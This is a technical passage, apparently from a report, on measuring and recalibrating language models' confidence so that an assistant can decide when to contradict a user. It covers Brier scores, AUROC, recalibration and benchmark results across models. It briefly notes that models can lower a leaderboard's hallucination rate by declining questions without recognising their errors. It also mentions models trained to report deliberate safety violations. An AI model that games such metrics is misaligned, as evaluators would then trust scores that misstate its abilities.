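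*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives another way to get the same numbers. Replacing each confidence value in signal D with the accuracy of its group, so that 0.99 becomes 0.9 and 0.80 becomes 0.3, lowers the Brier score from 0.279 to 0.15. This drop of 0.129 is the reliability term. Replacing every value with the overall accuracy of 0.6 instead gives a score of 0.24, and the resolution is the difference between 0.24 and 0.15, which is 0.09. The reliability term is therefore the improvement from perfect recalibration, and the resolution is how much better the recalibrated signal would be than no signal.

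| Signal | Confidence (share right) | ECE | AUROC | Reliability term | Resolution | Brier score | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 (60%) | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 (90%), 0.3 (30%) | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.150 | 350 |
| C | 0.7 (70%), 0.5 (50%) | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.230 | 50 |
| D | 0.99 (90%), 0.80 (30%) | 0.295 | 0.81 | 0.129 | 0.090 | 0.279 | −200 |

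### What calibration guarantees

None of the three calibrated signals does worse than never contradicting the user, and the same is true of any calibrated signal under this rule. When a calibrated signal has the value *c*, contradicting the user is worth *c*·*g* − (1 − *c*)·*l* on average, which is 3*c* − 2 here, with *g* = 1 and *l* = 2. Giving way is worth 0. The rule picks whichever is larger, so its value at confidence *c* is max(0, 3*c* − 2).

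Plotted against *c*, the gain stays at zero until *c* reaches 2/3 and then slopes upward. Because the graph bends only upward, it is convex, so its average height over several points is never less than its height at their average (Jensen's inequality). The average of a calibrated signal is the overall accuracy, here 0.6. The rule therefore gains an average of at least max(0, 3 × 0.6 − 2) per case, which is what the better of the two blanket policies, always contradicting and never contradicting, would gain. With signal B, the rule gains 0.35 per case, the average of 0.7 and 0, while the better blanket policy gains 0.

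*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives a short proof for medicine, where a doctor treats the patients whose predicted risk is above a threshold *t*. The standard measure there is net benefit, the share of all patients the doctor treats correctly minus *t*/(1 − *t*) times the share treated needlessly. With *t* = 2/3 the multiplier is 2, so net benefit equals the net gain per case here.

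Hoessly also turns the result into two checks on actual data. A rule does better than never acting if and only if the share of cases above the threshold in which the assistant was right is larger than the threshold. It does better than always acting if and only if the share of cases below the threshold in which the assistant was right is smaller than the threshold. Signal D fails the first check, since all 1,000 cases are above 2/3 and the assistant was right in only 60% of them. Calibration is sufficient for passing both checks but not necessary. The guarantee holds only on average over all cases together, and Hoessly gives an example in which it fails within a subgroup.

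Any gain beyond the better blanket policy has to come from resolution. A calibrated signal with no resolution is constant, like A, so any rule based on it is a blanket policy. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) reports a similar case in practice, where a language model sorted support tickets and could defer when unsure. For seven setups with prompted language models, a fixed break-even threshold led to deferring every ticket. This kept the classifiers' weak confidence signals from causing errors, but did not improve the classifiers themselves.

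Resolution doesn't help, though, if all the confidence values are on the same side of the threshold. Suppose a calibrated signal is 0.65 in half the cases and 0.55 in the other half. Its resolution is 0.0025, but both values are below the threshold, so the assistant never contradicts anyone and gains nothing. If the penalty for a mistaken contradiction were 1.5 instead of 2, the threshold would fall to 0.6, and the assistant would gain 62.5 over 1,000 cases by using the same signal, while both blanket policies would gain 0.

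### What recalibration can repair

A designer can repair signal D with temperature scaling, the most common method for neural networks. It converts each confidence value to log-odds, divides by a number *T* and converts back. A *T* above 1 pulls the values toward 0.5. Designers usually choose the *T* that makes the observed outcomes most likely, which is about 3.2 for signal D. This changes 0.99 to 0.81 and 0.80 to 0.61. The threshold of 2/3 now falls between them, so the assistant contradicts the same users as with signal B, and the net gain rises from −200 to 350.

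The repaired signal is still badly calibrated, with an ECE of about 0.20. The assistant is right in only 30% of the cases where D gives 0.80, but dividing log-odds by a positive number can never bring 0.80 below 0.5. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* (Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, 2021) calls logistic recalibration the most prominent method. It scales the log-odds and also adds a constant. Multiplying D's log-odds by 0.95 and subtracting 2.16 gives 0.9 and 0.3, which is signal B. This further step does not increase the gain, because the decisions were already right.

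*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact loss from miscalibration. Nothing is lost where reported confidence and true accuracy are on the same side of the threshold. Where they are on opposite sides, the loss per case is the distance between the true accuracy and the threshold, multiplied by *g* + *l* in the notation used here. Signal D loses nothing in its 0.99 group. In its 0.80 group the true accuracy is 0.3, so each case loses 3 × (0.667 − 0.3) = 1.1. The loss over 500 cases is 550, which is the whole difference between D's −200 and B's 350.

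They also prove that no rule using only the signal does better than recalibrating it and applying the threshold implied by how harmful each kind of mistake is. If accuracy never falls as confidence rises, the designer can leave the signal alone and move the threshold instead. For D, any threshold between 0.80 and 0.99 works. Moving the threshold can fail if accuracy falls as confidence rises. Suppose B's values were swapped, so that 0.9 marked the cases where the assistant was right 30% of the time. The resolution would still be 0.09, but the AUROC would be 0.19. Replacing each value with its group's accuracy would recover the 350, but no single cutoff above which the assistant contradicts users would do so.

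To see how much recalibration could help, Mishra and colleagues suggest keeping the costs fixed, trying every possible cutoff on the original signal and plotting the gain. The peak is the most that any order-preserving recalibration can achieve. For D the gain is −200 with a cutoff below 0.80, 350 with one between 0.80 and 0.99, and 0 above that. For A the only possible results are −200 and 0. Mishra and colleagues also prove that if a signal rises with accuracy and is calibrated at the threshold, no rescaled version of it does better. They therefore propose a recalibration that gives more weight to cases near the threshold, though this uses less of the data.

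Recalibration cannot make Signal A, or any other constant signal, discriminate. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) shows the same difference between real forecasts of solar flares, scored over 577 days. Forecasts from the Korean Space Weather Agency had a Brier score of 0.184, slightly better than the 0.193 for forecasts from Trinity College Dublin. But the Dublin forecasts were poorly calibrated (miscalibration of 0.034, against 0.007 for the Korean ones) and discriminated better (0.052 against 0.035). With an uncertainty component of 0.211, perfect recalibration would lower the Dublin score to 0.159 and the Korean score only to 0.176. Someone who can recalibrate the forecasts would therefore do better with the Dublin ones, despite their worse original score.

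Recalibration does not remove grouping loss, which is the variance of the true probabilities among cases that have the same confidence. Signal A is 0.6 for all 1,000 cases, but signal B shows that half of them have a 90% chance and half a 30% chance. The grouping loss in A is therefore at least 0.09, which equals B's resolution. Reducing grouping loss requires information that the signal lacks, and *Beyond calibration* (2022) proves that no invertible recalibration changes it.

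Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested how much this matters with six pretrained language models on 14 hate-speech datasets, at 11 different thresholds. Their estimate of the loss from miscalibration at the relevant threshold explained 88% of the variation in how much recalibration helped. ECE and other overall calibration errors explained very little of it, since a model can be poorly calibrated at probabilities that don't affect any decision. Isotonic regression, a simple method, improved decisions more than any of the newer recalibration methods. Methods that also used the text itself, such as retraining the model's last layer, improved decisions further. This suggests that the designer of an override rule who has recalibrated once should look for a better signal before a better recalibration method.

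### Why AUROC is not enough

If rescaling can fix calibration but not discrimination, it may seem that a designer should choose the signal with the highest AUROC and recalibrate it. This can go wrong. Compare two more calibrated signals on the same 1,000 cases:

- Signal E is 1 in 200 cases, all of which the assistant got right, and 0.5 in the other 800, of which it got 400 right.
- Signal F is 0 in 133 cases, all of which the user got right, and 0.692 in the other 867, of which the assistant got 600 right.

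Signals E and F both have an AUROC of about 0.67. With E, the assistant contradicts users only in the 200 sure cases and gains 200. With F, it contradicts 867 users, 267 of them wrongly, and gains 600 − 2 × 267 = 66. The other measures don't help the designer choose E, because both signals have an ECE of zero and F has the higher resolution (0.055 against 0.040) and the better Brier score (0.185 against 0.200).

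The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. The hit rate is the share of the assistant's right answers on which it would contradict the user, and the false alarm rate is the same share for its wrong answers. In the example, the net gain is 600 times the hit rate minus 800 times the false alarm rate. Lowering the threshold therefore increases the net gain only while the hit rate rises more than 4/3 times as fast as the false alarm rate, which is where the slope of the curve is above 4/3.

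The curve for signal E goes straight up to a hit rate of 1/3 with no false alarms, then continues with a slope of 2/3. The assistant should stop at the corner. The curve for signal F has a slope of 1.5 until the hit rate reaches 1. That is only slightly steeper than 4/3, so contradicting all those users brings only a small gain. The areas under the two curves are the same because AUROC also includes the parts of each curve where the assistant would never operate.

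F is better at some other penalties for a mistaken contradiction. If the penalty were only 0.5, the threshold would be 1/3 and F would gain 466.5, compared with 400 for E. The two are about equal when the penalty is 1.5 times the gain from a correct contradiction.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a benchmark of AI coding agents, includes an example with two fitted models, one with an AUROC of 0.770 and the other with 0.747. Suppose a team sees a million cases a month, one in a hundred of them positive, and can review only 5,000. The model with the higher AUROC catches 562 positives and the other catches 603.

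In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) explain that, for calibrated signals, AUROC averages performance over many thresholds, weighted by how often the signal takes each value. AUROC therefore weighs the harm of a mistaken contradiction differently for different signals, though that harm doesn't depend on which signal the designer picked. The Brier score treats all signals alike because it weights every threshold from 0 to 1 equally. But half of that range is below 0.5, where thresholds make sense only if a mistaken contradiction does less harm than a correct one does good, and few designers of an override rule would accept that assumption.

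Flores and colleagues therefore recommend averaging only over the plausible thresholds. A designer who believes that a mistaken contradiction is between one and five times as bad as a missed one would average over thresholds from 1/2 to 5/6. Over that range, F's average loss is about 14% higher than E's, even though F has the better ordinary Brier score.

A designer who knows how bad each kind of error is can skip the averaging and compare net gains. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) compares language models' confidence estimators this way, holding the model's answers and the rewards fixed and taking the difference in total utility. Only cases where the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold can then affect the result.

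### Faults in the measurements

Each signal above has only two values, with hundreds of cases at each. Real signals are messier, and all of these measures can then be misleading.

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose half of the answers have confidence 0.72 and are right 78% of the time, while the other half have confidence 0.78 and are right 72% of the time. A single bin from 0.7 to 0.8 has an average confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 75%, which gives an ECE of zero. Splitting that bin at 0.75 gives an ECE of 0.06. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote a review's claim that the choice of bins "enables the analyst to fudge results", on purpose or by accident.

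Researchers don't agree on which bins to use. *Know When You're Wrong* uses ten bins with equal numbers of cases. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) uses ten bins of equal width, and repeats the calculation with equal numbers of cases per bin as a check. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses 15 bins. The choice matters for stated confidence. In Ghosh and colleagues' data, stated confidence bunched near the top, so ten bins of equal width would put most of the cases in one bin.

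Binning can also make Murphy's decomposition inexact, because its three terms add up to the Brier score only if all the cases in a group have the same confidence. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* avoids this by computing the terms as differences between Brier scores, as with signal D above.

Dimitriadis and colleagues derive the bins from the data. They sort the cases by confidence and start with each case in its own group. Whenever a group has a higher accuracy than the next group up, they merge the two, and they continue until accuracy never falls as confidence rises. The accuracies of the final groups are the recalibrated values. Nobody has to choose a number of bins, and none of the terms can be negative. But the method assumes that higher confidence should mean higher accuracy, so it would show no resolution for a signal whose accuracy fell as confidence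 rose.

Small samples make calibration look worse than it is. If a signal is perfectly calibrated at 0.6 and a bin holds ten cases, the share of correct cases in that bin will differ from 0.6 by 0.12 on average, just by chance. With 100 cases per bin, the average difference is about 0.04. ECE adds up the absolute differences, so they don't cancel. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* attributes part of the extra miscalibration it found within small groups of requests to this bias.

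Measured resolution is also too high in small samples. Suppose someone adds meaningless random digits to signal A, which splits the 1,000 cases into 100 groups of ten. Some groups will have an accuracy of 80% and others 40% by luck, and the measured resolution will be about 0.024, more than twice that of signal C, which does carry some information. If every confidence value is different, each group holds one case and has an accuracy of 0 or 1, so the measured resolution reaches its maximum of 0.24 for any signal. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, call such a decomposition degenerate and useless in practice.

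*Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) concludes that the decomposition overstates what recalibration could achieve. The figures for the recalibrated solar flare forecasts are probably somewhat too optimistic for this reason. A designer can avoid this problem by recalibrating on one set of cases and measuring the result on another.

Rounding matters for confidences near 0 and 1. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, 724 of 728 answers with a reported confidence of 1.00 were correct, an accuracy of 99.45% (95% interval 98.60% to 99.85%). A confidence of exactly 1 would allow no errors, but this accuracy is compatible with a rounded 1.00, which can stand for anything from 0.995 up.

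Ties affect AUROC. With signal B, 75,000 of the 240,000 pairs are ties. Counting each tie as half a success gives 0.81, but software would report 0.66 if it counted ties as failures and 0.97 if it counted them as successes. Agreement among samples produces many ties, because the share of ten samples that agree is always a multiple of 0.1. This also limits the choice of threshold, since a threshold of 2/3 has the same effect as any other between 0.6 and 0.7.

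Measuring the net gain directly avoids the problems with bins and ties, but not the problem of small samples. If a designer drew another 1,000 disagreements of the same kind, the gain from signal B would typically differ from 350 by about 23, and the gain from signal C would typically differ from 50 by about 31. So 1,000 cases are plenty to show that B is worth using, but too few to be sure that C is any better than never contradicting a user.

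## How well models tell their right answers from their wrong ones

In the worked example, signal B had an AUROC of 0.81 and was clearly worth using, while signal C, at 0.60, was worth little. Researchers have measured AUROCs from about 0.5 to above 0.9 in language models, depending on the model, the questions and the confidence signal. They used ordinary test questions, on which no user had offered an opinion.

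### Stated confidence

In November, *EarthRecord* (2026) collected stated confidence from AI agents answering questions about four decades of satellite images.

| Model | AUROC | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong | Runs with confidence of 0.9 or more | Accuracy in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 1.9% | 100% |
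| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 54.6% | 97.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 45.4% | 98.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 89.1% | 84.9% |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol have the same AUROC, but their confidence scores are distributed very differently. If disagreements resembled these runs, an assistant with a confidence threshold of 0.9 would contradict users 1.9% of the time if built on Opus 5.5 and 54.6% of the time if built on GPT-6.1 Sol. Opus 5.5 was underconfident, since even its low-confidence answers were right 79.0% of the time. Recalibration could fix that, but it wouldn't make a model better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so Gemini 3 Flash's AUROC would stay at 0.67.

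The widest comparison is *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026), which tested 33 models in March and April 2026 on 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam. AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.765 and GPT-5.4 at 0.649. Accuracy did not predict AUROC well. Gemini 3 Flash matched Opus 4.6 in accuracy, at 95.1%, but no Gemini model had an AUROC above 0.765.

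Brier scores can show similar differences. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103. Opus 4.6 was right 76.0% of the time, so a constant confidence of 0.76 would have scored 0.182. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so a constant confidence of 0.827 would have scored 0.143. The models' stated confidences therefore improved on a constant by 0.079 for Opus 4.6 and by only 0.040 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The older Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.251, slightly worse than the 0.244 its constant would have scored.

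Small models often report almost the same confidence for every answer. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that models gave the top confidence rating on 87–97% of questions, with AUROCs between 0.527 and 0.683. The few remaining answers determined nearly all of the ranking.

Some published figures are unreliable. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.919 for GPT-5 on diagnosis, but the model made only about six errors in 108 trials. The first version of Cacioli's study reported an AUROC of 0.530 for GPT-oss-120B because the program that read the replies filled in a confidence of 50 whenever it failed to find a number. This happened on 980 of 1,500 questions. On the replies where the model's own confidence was recorded, the AUROC was 0.800.

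The choice of questions also affects AUROC. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) points out that discrimination depends heavily on how well the model performs the task, so a difference in AUROC between two tasks need not reflect a difference in self-assessment. A test that mixes trivial questions with nearly impossible ones makes even a weak confidence signal look good.

### Agreement among samples and semantic entropy

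*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* compares stated confidence with agreement in three open-weight reasoning models across 17 tasks. Agreement is the share of a model's answers that match its most common one, and reasoning models write long chains of thought before answering.

With a single answer, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.713 in mathematics, 0.738 in other sciences and 0.685 in the humanities. Agreement among eight answers did better, at 0.794, 0.755 and 0.713, but it took eight times the computation, and each answer could run to 60,000 tokens (word fragments). Averaging the stated confidence over the same eight answers did slightly better than agreement.

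Averaging agreement and stated confidence worked best. With only two answers, the average had AUROCs of 0.842, 0.802 and 0.749, higher than either signal alone achieved with eight. One likely reason is that two answers either match or differ, so agreement alone produces many ties, which stated confidence can break. Going from two answers to eight raised the average's AUROC by only 0.02 in the sciences and humanities and by 0.04 in mathematics. In law, the AUROC was still only 0.681 with eight answers.

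Counting matches is harder when answers are sentences. "Once a week" and "every seven days" differ in wording but mean the same thing. Semantic entropy deals with this by first grouping the answers by meaning. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ · ln *p*ₖ

Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, which indicates high confidence. A split of six to four gives 0.67, and six matching answers plus four that all differ give 1.23. Simple agreement would be 0.6 in both cases. Measuring entropy this way requires several full answers, plus another model or program to decide which ones mean the same. Yona and colleagues report that Farquhar and colleagues (2024) found an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task.

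### Output probabilities

A model assigns a probability to each word it might write next. For a question with a fixed set of answers, a designer can calculate the model's confidence in an answer by dividing that answer's probability by the total for all the permitted answers. If "true" has a probability of 0.3 and "false" 0.1, with the rest spread over other words, the confidence in "true" is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

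For open questions, *Know When You're Wrong* gives the model its own answer and asks whether that answer is correct. The confidence is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". This takes one extra token. Five open-weight models had average AUROCs between 0.749 and 0.810 over seven tasks, which included both fixed-choice and open questions.

Some models from the previous section ranked their answers well but were poorly calibrated. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, Qwen3 4B had an AUROC of 0.829 and an ECE of 0.255. Its probabilities were too extreme, falling close to 0 on questions where its accuracy was low and jumping close to 1 once accuracy passed a certain level. Rescaling could correct much of this, so discrimination is the smaller problem for these models.

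But asking a model to check itself does not always work. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested this with three models on questions about tables, and the AUROCs were only 0.51 to 0.61. For a Gemini model, the self-check scored 0.507, while the confidence it stated with its answer scored 0.812. The two papers used different tasks, so designers would have to test the method on the questions they care about.

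How well a confidence signal works also depends on the form of the answer. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared confidence signals in 23 open-weight models. On multiple-choice questions, output probabilities had the best calibration and discrimination. When the models wrote answers freely, the average probability of the words was less well calibrated than hedges such as "probably", because that average partly measures how natural the wording is. Many commercial services do not reveal output probabilities.

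### Internal probes

The main drawback of a probe is that training it takes thousands of marked answers. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* trained its probes for two GLM models on 11,835 forecasts each. The probe for GLM-4.5-Air had an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.691 for stated confidence. For GLM-4.7-Flash the figures were 0.768 and 0.669, but this gain was no longer statistically clear after the researchers removed cases in which the reasoning had already revealed the answer.

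Probes do not always discriminate better than the alternatives. On Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model built for forecasting, the probe scored 0.756 for discrimination and stated confidence scored 0.758. The probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093. In mathematics, by contrast, a probe on Qwen3-8B scored 0.894 for discrimination, while the best alternative, the probability of the words in the response, scored 0.752.

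*When Words Fall Short* (2026) combines a model's written reasoning about its confidence with its internal activity. On mathematics, this method had an average AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.638 for the confidence that GPT-5 mini stated and 0.584 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The comparison favours the new method because the researchers trained it on mathematics problems but used the two commercial models, both small ones from 2025, without further training.

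| Signal | Cost beyond one answer | Example | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | A few words | Claude Opus 5.5, satellite images, 2026 (*EarthRecord*) | 0.79 |
| Agreement | Seven more answers | Three open reasoning models, sciences, 2026 (*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*) | 0.755 |
| Agreement and stated number | One more answer | Same models and tasks | 0.802 |
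| Semantic entropy | Several more answers and a comparison of meanings | 30 model–task pairs, 2024 (Yona and colleagues) | 0.79 |
| Output probabilities | At most one token, with access to probabilities | Qwen3 30B, seven tasks, 2026 (*Know When You're Wrong*) | 0.810 |
| Probe | Training data and access to the model's internals | GLM-4.5-Air, forecasts, 2026 (*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*) | 0.783 |

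The rows come from different questions and models, so the small differences between them do not show which signal is best. A designer who can use only a commercial interface can start with the model's stated confidence and ask the question again when the stakes justify it.

### What an AUROC of 0.7 or 0.8 costs

Yona and colleagues found that most published AUROCs for realistic factual questions are between 0.70 and 0.85. Besides the semantic entropy results, they cite a best figure of 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions and a range of 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini writing biographies. Their examples come from older models, but the newer measurements are not much higher. The larger Claude and GPT models in *EarthRecord* scored between 0.76 and 0.84, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.649 in Cacioli's test, which is below the 0.70 to 0.85 range.

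Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, 75% of them right, to show what such values mean in practice. They drew the confidence of right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions that resemble published results, then recalibrated the scores until calibration was nearly perfect. The AUROC was 0.71. To cut wrong answers from 25% to 5% of all questions, the model had to withhold its least confident answers, including 52% of its right ones. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would withhold about 28% of its right answers. That share would fall below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more, which they say is far above any reported for questions that depend on knowledge.

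The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model leaves unanswered. Out of 100 questions, the simulated model gives about 36 right answers and five wrong ones, so 12% of the answers users see are wrong. Reducing that figure to 5% with the same two distributions would mean withholding about 97% of the right answers.

The 52% loss also depends on the strict target. In the simulation, that target corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 0.82, which is best only if a wrong answer does about four and a half times as much harm as a right one does good. With the threshold of 2/3 from the earlier examples, the model would keep 85% of its right answers and 58% of its wrong ones. If 1,000 disagreements followed the same pattern, with the assistant right in 750 and the user in 250, contradicting the user every time would score 750 − 500 = 250. Using the signal would score about 351,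 and perfect discrimination would score 750. A signal with an AUROC of 0.71 is therefore useful, but here it gives only about a fifth of the possible improvement.

### Whether the gap is fundamental

Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may lack the information to tell all their correct answers from their errors. They cite proofs that no computable model can verify every truth, probes that fail on new kinds of question, and models that learned to report deliberate safety violations but not factual errors.

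The proofs are about the full set of possible questions, so they set no limit on AUROC for questions about drug doses or dates alone. The failed probes and confessions are more relevant, but a better method might still succeed. Yona and colleagues reply that this objection assumes a model represents truth in the same way even for very obscure facts, which they doubt.

Some of the gap comes from training. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from three open-weight models. The models stated a confidence below 0.5 on fewer than 5% of answers, and high confidence was common even on wrong ones. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, which strengthens the responses that earn a high reward. The reward was 1 for a right answer, minus the squared error of the stated confidence.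 This training lowered the ECE but did not raise the AUROC.

They explain this by showing that training can only reinforce numbers the model already states. Suppose the model is right on 30% of a type of question and almost always states 0.9. Its expected squared error is 0.57, and stating 0.3 would cut that by 0.36, to 0.21. But training pushes the model toward a number in proportion to how often the model already states it. If it states 0.3 once in a thousand answers, the push is about 0.001 × 0.36, which is close to zero. The model instead shifts between the few high numbers it already uses, which can improve the average without separating right answers from wrong ones.

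Their remedy is to train the model on examples before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and set each response's target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the success rate is 30%, right responses get 0.65 and wrong ones 0.15, so the average over all responses is still 0.30. They also balance the examples so that every confidence level appears equally often. Across 16 benchmarks and five reinforcement learning methods, the extra training improved both calibration and discrimination and left accuracy about the same.

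Other training experiments had similar results. *Know When You're Wrong* reports that training Qwen3-4B to reproduce correct example answers raised its average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879 and cut its ECE from 0.163 to 0.034. Reinforcement learning and training on preferred answers made both worse. The training examples covered the same seven tasks as the test, so the gain might be smaller on unfamiliar questions.

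Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EPICAR*, trained models to solve mathematics problems and to judge whether their own solutions were right, using both successful and failed attempts. AUROC rose from 0.676 to 0.835 for Qwen-3-4B and from 0.727 to 0.797 for Qwen-3-8B, but only from 0.544 to 0.595 for Llama-3-8B. The expected calibration error (ECE) of Qwen-3-4B also rose, from 0.093 to 0.137. Although its confidence scores became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, they became less accurate as probabilities, which a designer could correct by recalibrating.

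Discrimination can also improve from one model generation to the next for different reasons. Cacioli took the questions that an older model had answered wrongly with confidence of at least 70 and gave them to its successor. Between Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, AUROC rose from 0.565 to 0.771, mainly because the newer model got 82.6% of those questions right. It was still highly confident when wrong, averaging 90.8 on the questions that only it missed. Between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, AUROC rose from 0.708 to 0.798, and the newer model was also less confident on the errors that remained (81.2, down from 89.1).

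The Claude result is evidence that models can improve in ways other than learning more facts. However, progress then stalled, with the next two versions of Opus scoring 0.806 and 0.792. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) also found that changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, can affect accuracy without a matching change in how informative the model's confidence is.

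Most of the highest AUROCs come from mathematics. After eight answers, the reasoning models' combined signal reached 0.884 there and 0.770 in the humanities. A model can check a calculation by repeating it another way, because a slip would probably make the results differ, but it has no comparable way to check an obscure date that it learned wrongly. Training and sampling may therefore close much of the gap where models can check their work, while the conjecture of Yona and colleagues remains plausible for obscure facts.

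### Guessing rates

Public leaderboards have newer data but measure something else. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks factual questions in fields such as law and health, and models may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, was third at 8%. The even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier version, *AA-Omniscience*.

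Such small models presumably know few of the answers, but they can get a low rate by declining most questions. A model that would get 60 of 100 questions right has a hallucination rate of 100% if it answers them all. If it declines half of them at random, it gives 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and the rate drops to 20 out of 70, or 29%, though the model still has no ability to recognize its errors.

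Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and ignores refusals. Declining at random would lower this model's net score from 20 to 10. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest net score, 67, and answered 79% of all the questions correctly. If the net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, Claude Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of all the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate would then be about 57%, much higher than LFM3-1.7B's, even though about 87% of Claude Fable 5.2's answers would be right.

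Neither number isolates discrimination, because the rate also depends on how willing a model is to answer, and the net score also depends on how much it knows. To measure discrimination, Artificial Analysis would need the model's confidence on every question and the answers it would have given to those it declined. The 4% for the Gemini models may mean that they discriminate very well or that they declined many questions they could have answered.

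### Confidently wrong answers

Signal B was 0.9 in 500 cases, and the assistant was wrong in 50 of them. No threshold on signal B can separate those 50 mistakes from the 450 correct contradictions, so raising the threshold above 0.9 would prevent all 500.

Current models make confident errors at very different rates. In *EarthRecord*, wrong answers with a confidence of 0.9 or more made up about 0.5% of the runs for GPT-6 Astra, 1.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 13% for Gemini 3 Flash. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six labs answered questions for which the relevant evidence was hard to find. Under the paper's provisional corrected scoring, about half of their wrong answers had a stated confidence above 80 out of 100. This share varied with the scoring method, but a substantial number of confident errors remained under every method.

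A different signal from the same model may catch some of these errors, as the gains from combining stated confidence with agreement among repeated answers suggest. But if the model has learned something false, those answers will agree, and its internal activity may look the same as it does for a fact. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge can remove them.

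More reasoning does not reliably help a model catch its errors. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* compared Eternis-Forecaster 32B's immediate answers with its answers after reasoning. When the immediate answer was wrong, the model had usually given the right one no noticeable probability. Reasoning corrected only 4% of the wrong answers and left 72% unchanged. Catching these errors takes information from outside the model, such as a search result or a correction from a user who knows the answer.

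## Checking calibration within groups of questions and users

The topic of a question is nearly always available as information beyond the confidence signal. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, give the example of a model that answers questions about US state capitals and about academic citations for theorems in functional analysis. The model could be underconfident about capitals and overconfident about citations, yet be perfectly calibrated over the two topics together.

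Suppose 1,000 disagreements are split equally between these topics, and the assistant's confidence is always 0.7. It is right in 475 of the 500 disagreements about capitals and 225 of the 500 about citations, or 700 of the 1,000 overall, so its overall calibration error is zero. With the threshold of 2/3 from the earlier examples, the assistant contradicts every user and gains 700 − 2 × 300 = 100. It gains 425 on capitals but loses 325 on citations, so it would gain 425 if it contradicted users only about capitals.

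Such errors can also affect particular groups of people. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024) cites a finding by Obermeyer and colleagues that systems for identifying high-risk patients for extra care had different calibration errors for different racial groups. If a hospital offers the care to everyone whose predicted risk is above a threshold, patients of different races can have unequal access to it.

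### What multicalibration requires

*Multicalibration* (Hebert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) proposed a stricter standard as a measure of fairness. A signal is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within every group on a list. The groups may overlap, so one question can be both "about mathematics" and "at high-school level".

To state this exactly, let *f* be the confidence in a case and *y* the outcome (1 or 0), as in the Brier score. For a group *g* and a confidence level *p*, the gap is

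Δ(*p*, *g*) = average of (*y* − *f*) over the cases in *g* where *f* = *p*

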